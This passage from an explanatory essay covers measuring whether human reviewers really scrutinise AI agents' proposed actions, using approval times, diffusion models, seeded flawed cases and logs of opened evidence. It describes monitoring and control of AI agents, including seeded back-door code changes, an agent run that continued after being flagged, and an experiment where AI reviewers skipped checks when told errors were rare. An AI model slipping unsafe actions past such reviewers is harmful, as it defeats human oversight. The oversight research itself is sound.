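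When many reviewers skim and many others read carefully, an auditor can spot the two groups by plotting approval times and looking for two peaks. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) attributes two peaks in response times to differences in how test takers behave. Once nearly every reviewer skims, the second peak disappears, but the auditor can still detect skimming by setting a minimum time based on reading speed.

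A company could get a better baseline from reference reviews, in which a few knowledgeable people examine a sample of past requests with enough time and no queue waiting. It would keep the times only from reviews in which the reviewer found the facts on which the verdict depended. The median of these times would estimate how long an adequate review takes, rather than how long the company's reviews usually take.

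Reference reviews have their own biases. Experts may need less time than ordinary reviewers, and people who know the company is timing them may read more slowly than necessary. Reference reviews also cost money, so a company will probably have them for only a few hundred requests and will have to predict reference times for the rest from the requests' features. But even a small sample can show whether the whole office has become hasty. If reviewers typically take a fifth of the reference time, the company has a reason to investigate, even if their times look normal compared with one another's.

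### Do a reviewer's times rise with difficulty?

An auditor can also check whether a reviewer takes longer over more demanding requests. A reviewer who considers each request usually should, while one who clicks "approve" as soon as a request appears will take about the same time over all of them.

*A New Person‐Fit Statistic for the Lognormal Model for Response Times* (Sinharay, 2018) develops a statistic for checking how well one test taker's times fit the log-time model. A simpler check is to plot the log of each of a reviewer's times against the expected log time and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means her times rise in proportion to the expected times, and a slope of 0 means they do not change with the expected times. The four invented reviewers below each handle requests with expected times of 6, 12, 40 and 80 seconds.

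| What the reviewer does | Times (seconds) | Slope | Typical share of expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 7, 11, 44, 75 | 0.96 | 102% |
| Approves on sight | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Reads the first half of every request | 3, 6, 20, 40 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Scrolls down to the button without reading | 3, 4, 9, 14 | 0.61 | 28% |

The test detects the reviewer who approves requests on sight, but it would not detect the one who reads only half of each request, whose times have the best slope of the four. The reviewer who scrolls also does fairly well, because longer requests take longer to scroll through. Rising times show that something about the case affected the reviewer, but that could be just the length of the page.

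An auditor can remove the effect of scrolling by comparing requests of the same length. If a reviewer takes longer over the harder ones, she has probably responded to their content, but she may not have deliberated. In the share-picking experiment described earlier, conflicting forecasts slowed even people who were told to decide intuitively.

In *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, which models careless survey answers, an attentive person takes longer over questions that are slow for everyone and over questions where their own position is close to the borderline between two answers. Attentive people's times therefore need not follow a question's general difficulty. A question about enjoying parties is quick for someone who loves them and slow for someone who is unsure. Likewise, a request may be borderline for one reviewer and obvious to another who knows the project.

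Flat times are stronger evidence than rising ones, but they can also have innocent explanations. A reviewer may have examined the hardest changes while the agent was working on them, so she only had to click approve at the end. She may also give up quickly on very hard cases, as the theory of optimal stopping predicts, which would make her times look flat even if she reviewed the other requests properly.

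Errors in the auditor's estimates can also flatten the line. If half of the variation in the estimated log times is random error, a reviewer whose times follow the true difficulty exactly will have a slope of about 0.5. If a reviewer's requests all have similar expected times, the slope will be too uncertain to use. With 50 requests spread as widely as those in the table, and remainders with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the slope is about 0.07. If the expected log times have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.35, and the auditor could easily mistake a careful reviewer for a careless one.

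The test is therefore most useful for reviewers who handle a wide range of requests. If a reviewer spends four or five seconds on everything from a directory listing to a change in the payment system, and had no earlier chance to examine the work, her approval times give good reason to doubt that she is reviewing carefully.

### What the remainder contains

An auditor can use the log-time model to correct approval times for the case and the reviewer, but the model does not justify treating the remainder as a score for scrutiny. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* classifies van der Linden's approach as a measurement model rather than a process model, meaning that it describes how times vary without explaining how people produce them. The overview also notes that a person's measured speed depends on an unknown trade-off between speed and accuracy. Someone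 who took the test again and tried harder to be accurate would be measured as slower and more able.

The remainder is the part of the approval time that the other two terms don't predict. It can reflect extra caution, but also a phone call, a lapse of attention or an error in the expected time. It also reflects how well a particular case suits a particular person. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* describes test questions that take one person relatively more or less time than the average person. An engineer who approves a change to code she wrote may have a strongly negative remainder because she understood the change at once.

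In the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer's times also vary widely by chance, even when her caution and the case's difficulty stay the same. An auditor with perfect knowledge of the case and the reviewer would therefore still see large differences between actual and expected times that had nothing to do with scrutiny.

Better scrutiny can even make the remainder negative. When the cautious reviewer in the earlier example opened the one configuration file that settled the matter, she became more accurate and finished in about half the time. If the auditor expected the longer time, her remainder would be about −0.7, and she would look as hasty as the person who spent 20 seconds on a 40-second request.

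The malicious build command has the opposite effect. It looks routine, so its expected time might be five seconds. A reviewer who puzzles over it for five minutes may have the highest remainder in the log, even though nothing on her screen could reveal the danger.

Remainders can still help a company decide which approvals to check again. Suppose it has 5,000 approvals and can re-examine 100. It could choose the 50 with the most negative remainders and another 50 at random. If it finds 10 mistakes among the fast approvals and 2 among the random ones, the remainder is useful for locating mistakes, even though 40 of the 50 fast approvals were right. If the two groups contain similar numbers of mistakes, the company has no evidence that the corrected times help it judge its reviewers' work, and it would do better to test the reviewers on cases with known answers.

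## Testing scrutiny with cases whose answers are known

A company can measure how often its reviewers are right by testing them on cases with known answers. An approval log does not record this. Without accuracy data, an auditor can't tell a cautious reviewer from one whose cases are hard, because very different combinations of caution and difficulty produce the same average decision time.

### Why time alone is not enough

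In the drift-diffusion model, the mean decision time depends on both the drift rate v and the caution b. Every reviewer below takes 1 unit of time on average (with s = 1):

| Caution b | Drift rate v | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.05 | 0.53 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 99.97% |

Someone who guesses and someone who almost never errs would have the same average decision time. Their accuracy would differ, because accuracy depends on the product of v and b, while decision time depends largely on the ratio b/v. An analyst who knows both measures can therefore solve for v and b.

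Recorded times also include non-decision time, so there are three unknowns and only two measurements. In 2007, the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman published the EZ-diffusion model, which uses the variance of the response times as the third measurement. If non-decision time is constant, it delays every response equally, which raises the mean but leaves the variance unchanged. Accuracy and variance then give v and b, and the mean is needed only to find the non-decision time.

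Let P be the share of right answers, M the mean response time and V its variance. The calculation is

L = ln(P / (1 − P))

v = s · [L · (P − ½ − L·P·(1 − P)) / V]^(1/4)

b = L·s² / (2v)

non-decision time = M − (b/v) · (2P − 1)

L is the log odds of a right answer, which the model sets equal to 2vb/s². The line for v comes from solving the model's variance formula, which Sawarni and colleagues give alongside those for accuracy and mean time. The last line subtracts the mean decision time from the mean response time. (Wagenmakers and his colleagues work with the full distance between the bounds, which is 2b.)

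Suppose three reviewers each judge a set of short test requests, and each takes 5 seconds on average. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Standard deviation of times | Drift rate v | Caution b | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.0 s | 0.58 | 1.90 | 2.4 s |
| B | 75% | 2.0 s | 0.33 | 1.66 | 2.5 s |
| C | 75% | 0.66 s | 0.58 | 0.95 | 4.2 s |

For Reviewer A, L = ln 9 = 2.20 and V = 2² = 4. The expression in square brackets is 2.20 × (0.4 − 0.198) / 4 = 0.111, and its fourth root is 0.577. Her caution is 2.20 / (2 × 0.577) = 1.90. Her mean decision time is (1.90 / 0.577) × 0.8 = 2.6 seconds, which leaves 2.4 seconds for everything else.

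Reviewer C gets as much from the evidence as A does, but requires half as much evidence before deciding. Reviewer B is nearly as cautious as A but gets much less from the evidence. A clearer screen or some training might help B, while C needs to wait for more evidence before deciding.

### Where EZ-diffusion breaks down

The method is simple because it assumes that people start out favouring neither answer, and that drift rate, starting point and non-decision time do not vary from trial to trial, as van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2016) explain in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*. Critics have called it "too EZ". To see how much these assumptions matter, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues simulated experiments in which all three quantities did vary, with 10 to 50 people per group and 50 to 200 trials per person. EZ-diffusion still detected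 differences in drift rate and caution between groups more often than the full model that had generated the data. The full model has more parameters than data sets of this size can reliably estimate.

A company comparing two groups of reviewers on many short test cases could therefore reasonably use EZ-diffusion. The method is less suited to long reviews, because the diffusion model is meant for quick, single-stage decisions. The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* also lists constant parameters among the model's central assumptions, and they are unlikely to stay constant over a five-minute review. Many reviewers also start out inclined to approve. *EZ does it! Extensions of the EZ-diffusion model* describes a version that estimates this starting point, but a long review is still not a single-stage decision.

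Interruptions distort the estimates even more, because the method relies on the variance. Suppose Reviewer A takes a one-minute phone call during one of 50 test cases. The variance of her times rises from 4 to about 75, and the method now puts her drift rate at 0.28 and her caution at 3.95, which makes her appear twice as cautious. The analyst can at least tell that something is wrong, because her estimated non-decision time is minus 5 seconds. *EZ does it!* also introduces a "robust" version that allows for some contaminated times.

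A different problem arises when a reviewer makes no errors, because P is then 1 and L is infinite. For this reason, *Surprising Threats Accelerate Conscious Perception* excluded 24 of its 63 participants, who had scored 100% in at least one condition. *Attention Networks in Deaf Youth*, a 2026 study, instead lowered perfect scores by 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials, which amounts to assuming half an error. With this adjustment and the same variance, a reviewer with no errors in 500 cases gets a caution estimate 32% higher than one with no errors in 50.

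EZ-diffusion therefore works best in a test session with dozens of short cases that are hard enough to produce mistakes. It is much less suitable for live approvals, where bad requests are rare and reviews can be long. A company can still measure accuracy in live approvals and use it directly, without a model of how people decide.

### Planting cases among real requests

A seeded case is a harmless test case with a known right answer, placed among real ones. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of bad seeded cases she refuses. It comes close to measuring scrutiny as defined at the start, since it shows how often her examination changes the verdict when the case is bad.

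Hsu and colleagues recommend this test to banks and say the bank should intercept the seeded wrong proposals so that approving one has no effect. A seeded payment to the wrong account must not go through, even if a reviewer approves it, and a seeded refusal should not lead anyone to investigate a problem that does not exist.

Researchers at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, have proposed a similar test for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), calls on US policymakers to set a standard for reporting how many seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It also proposes measuring how often people override deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Other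 fields already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. According to the paper, outside testers have seeded failures to test AI companies' automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

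Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report review times too, but they regard a long time as a bad sign because an agent can keep doing harm until somebody stops it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that reported only times could improve them by having its reviewers skim. Reporting the catch rate as well would expose the skimming.

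*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article on AI in software security, also combines the two kinds of measurement. Its indicators of effective oversight include the share of seeded faults that reviewers catch, the median review time compared with the time available, and how often reviewers override the machine compared with how often it errs. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing.

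A catch rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests, since someone who refuses 70% of all requests at random will catch 70% of the bad ones.

### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded cases, or 70%. Her true catch rate could be quite different, because 20 cases is a small sample. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, the Agresti–Coull method, adds about two catches and two misses to the data first:

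(14 + 1.92) / (20 + 3.84) = 66.8%

66.8% ± 1.96 × √(0.668 × 0.332 / 23.84) = 66.8% ± 18.9 points

The interval runs from about 48% to 86%, so she may miss anywhere from half of such cases to one in seven. A colleague who catches 17 of 20 has an interval of 63% to 96%, and chance could easily account for the difference between their scores.

With 70 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. But if a reviewer handles 50 requests a day and one is a seeded case, she needs 100 working days to see 100 seeded cases, and her habits may change in that time. A company can learn about its reviewers as a group much sooner. Ten reviewers would see 200 seeded cases in 20 working days, and 140 catches would give an interval of roughly 63% to 76%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger if reviewers differ a lot, because the company then learns less from 20 cases reviewed by one person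 than from 20 cases reviewed by 20 people.

The same 200 cases would also show whether time-to-approve indicates scrutiny in that office. If reviewers spent much longer on the 140 cases they caught than on the 60 they missed, and the cases were similarly difficult, a long time would be some evidence of scrutiny there. If the times were about the same, the company would have little reason to use them as a measure of scrutiny.

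### Why a measured catch rate is probably too high

People who write seeded cases may plant errors that are easier to catch than real ones, and how easy they are can depend on the type of error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted five kinds of wrong figure in financial briefs that AI reviewers then checked. The reviewers caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which appeared twice in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other four kinds. A company could therefore raise its catch rate considerably by planting different kinds of error.

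One solution is to build seeded cases from mistakes that agents have made. Another is to measure how much reviewers' performance differs between seeded and real flaws. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own flaws by their miss rate on independently seeded flaws. If reviewers miss 45% of the real flaws that a later audit finds and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5, and they catch 55% of real flaws instead of 70%. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the machine have the same blind spots. The seeded flaws could also have been easier to catch, but in both cases the company should lower its estimate of how many real flaws reviewers catch. The audit has to be independent of the reviewers, or it will miss the same flaws they did.

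Seeding also makes bad requests more common, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. Lijo cites a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that found this effect in visual searches. If one real request in 1,000 is bad and a company adds one bad seeded case for every 50 real requests, reviewers will see bad requests about 20 times as often as before. A company that tests its reviewers for two weeks a year will therefore probably overestimate how well they do in the other fifty. This is much less of a problem if the seeding never stops, because reviewers then always work under test conditions. Ghanem recommends regular exposure to seeded faults partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking.

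Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests plausibly overstate real-world detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. If every seeded payment goes to the same invented supplier, a reviewer can refuse those payments, approve everything else unread and score 100%. Ghanem advises keeping the test cases secret and rotating them. A company can check for this problem by introducing a new type of seeded case and seeing whether the catch rate drops. Reviewers can know that tests exist, but if they can't tell which requests are tests, they can do well only by examining every request.

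All three problems inflate the measured catch rate. A rate of 50% is therefore a clear sign of poor scrutiny, but a rate of 95% is reassuring only about errors similar to the seeded ones.

### An experiment on AI reviewers

A catch rate shows how often reviewers miss errors, but not whether they failed to look at the evidence or looked at it and misjudged it. In October 2026, Lijo, an independent researcher, reported an experiment that separates these two causes. The reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

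Each reviewer, a separate session of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked a brief that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. It could look up the companies' official financial statements one line at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. The software counted the lookups. The reviewer was instructed to treat each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. By that measure, checking all nine lines (27 minutes) is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

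When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewers largely followed this arithmetic. At 2%, three in four checked nothing. At 5%, where the costs of checking everything and checking nothing are nearly equal, 54% checked every line. At 10% and above, all the reviewers did. Very few checked only some of the lines.

In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs contained an error, and reviewers who knew this let no errors through. Lijo then told other reviewers of the same briefs that the rate was 3%. They made about seven fewer lookups on average, and 29 of the 40 made none. They let errors through in 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%), which was three-quarters of the 12 that contained one.

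A third group was also told that the error rate was 3%, but with an instruction to treat such claims as unverified. The instruction hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing, and errors got through in 17.5% of the briefs.

Across the three groups, the reviewers handled 36 briefs with an error. In 20 of them, the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, and it corrected the error every time. In the other 16, the reviewer looked up no such line and missed the error. The false error rate made the reviewers stop looking for errors, but it did not make them worse at recognising errors in front of them.

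The 20 out of 20 result comes from a small sample, so the true rate of failure after opening the right line could be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Errors were also easy to recognise because reviewers only had to compare a figure in the brief with the official one. The reviewers were all the same model, and their instructions stated the costs. People are more likely than these reviewers to look at the right evidence and misread it. A few participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study did this, but in many more cases participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.

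### Recording which evidence a reviewer opened

Lijo could explain the misses because the software recorded which lines each reviewer had looked up. A company could record the same information for approvals: which files, earlier steps and test results a reviewer opened before deciding. For a seeded case, it knows which item exposes the flaw, because it planted the flaw. It can then split the catch rate into two parts:

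catch rate = share opened × share caught after opening + share not opened × share caught without opening

Two reviewers could each catch 14 of 20 seeded cases for different reasons. One opens the decisive evidence in 15 cases, catches 14 of those, and misses the five in which she does not open it. The other opens it in all 20 cases but recognises the problem in only 14. She needs to look at the evidence more often, while he needs more expertise or a clearer display. Their approval times might not reveal this difference, since he could read quickly and she could spend a long time on files that do not matter.

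For real requests, nobody knows beforehand where a flaw might be, but a company can often say what a proper review of each type of request should include. Before approving a file for an outside recipient, a reviewer should see where its contents came from. Before approving a build command in an unfamiliar project, she should open the build files. For the malicious build described earlier, a 40-second review that included reading the build script could be more useful than five minutes spent on the approval screen. The company could tell these two reviews apart by logging which files the reviewer opened. If it logged only durations, it would wrongly favour the longer review.

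The record is more informative about evidence a reviewer did not open. If she never opened the build files, in the approval tool or anywhere else, they can't have influenced her decision. Opening them doesn't show that she read or understood them. An auditor also has to allow for evidence that the reviewer saw earlier, that a colleague described to her, or that the approval screen already displayed, as with Hossain and colleagues' ledger.

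Reviewers who know that the company records which files they open can open every file without reading any. The share of reviews in which the right file was opened would then rise, while the catch rate on seeded cases stayed the same. A company that starts recording opened files should therefore also keep using seeded cases.
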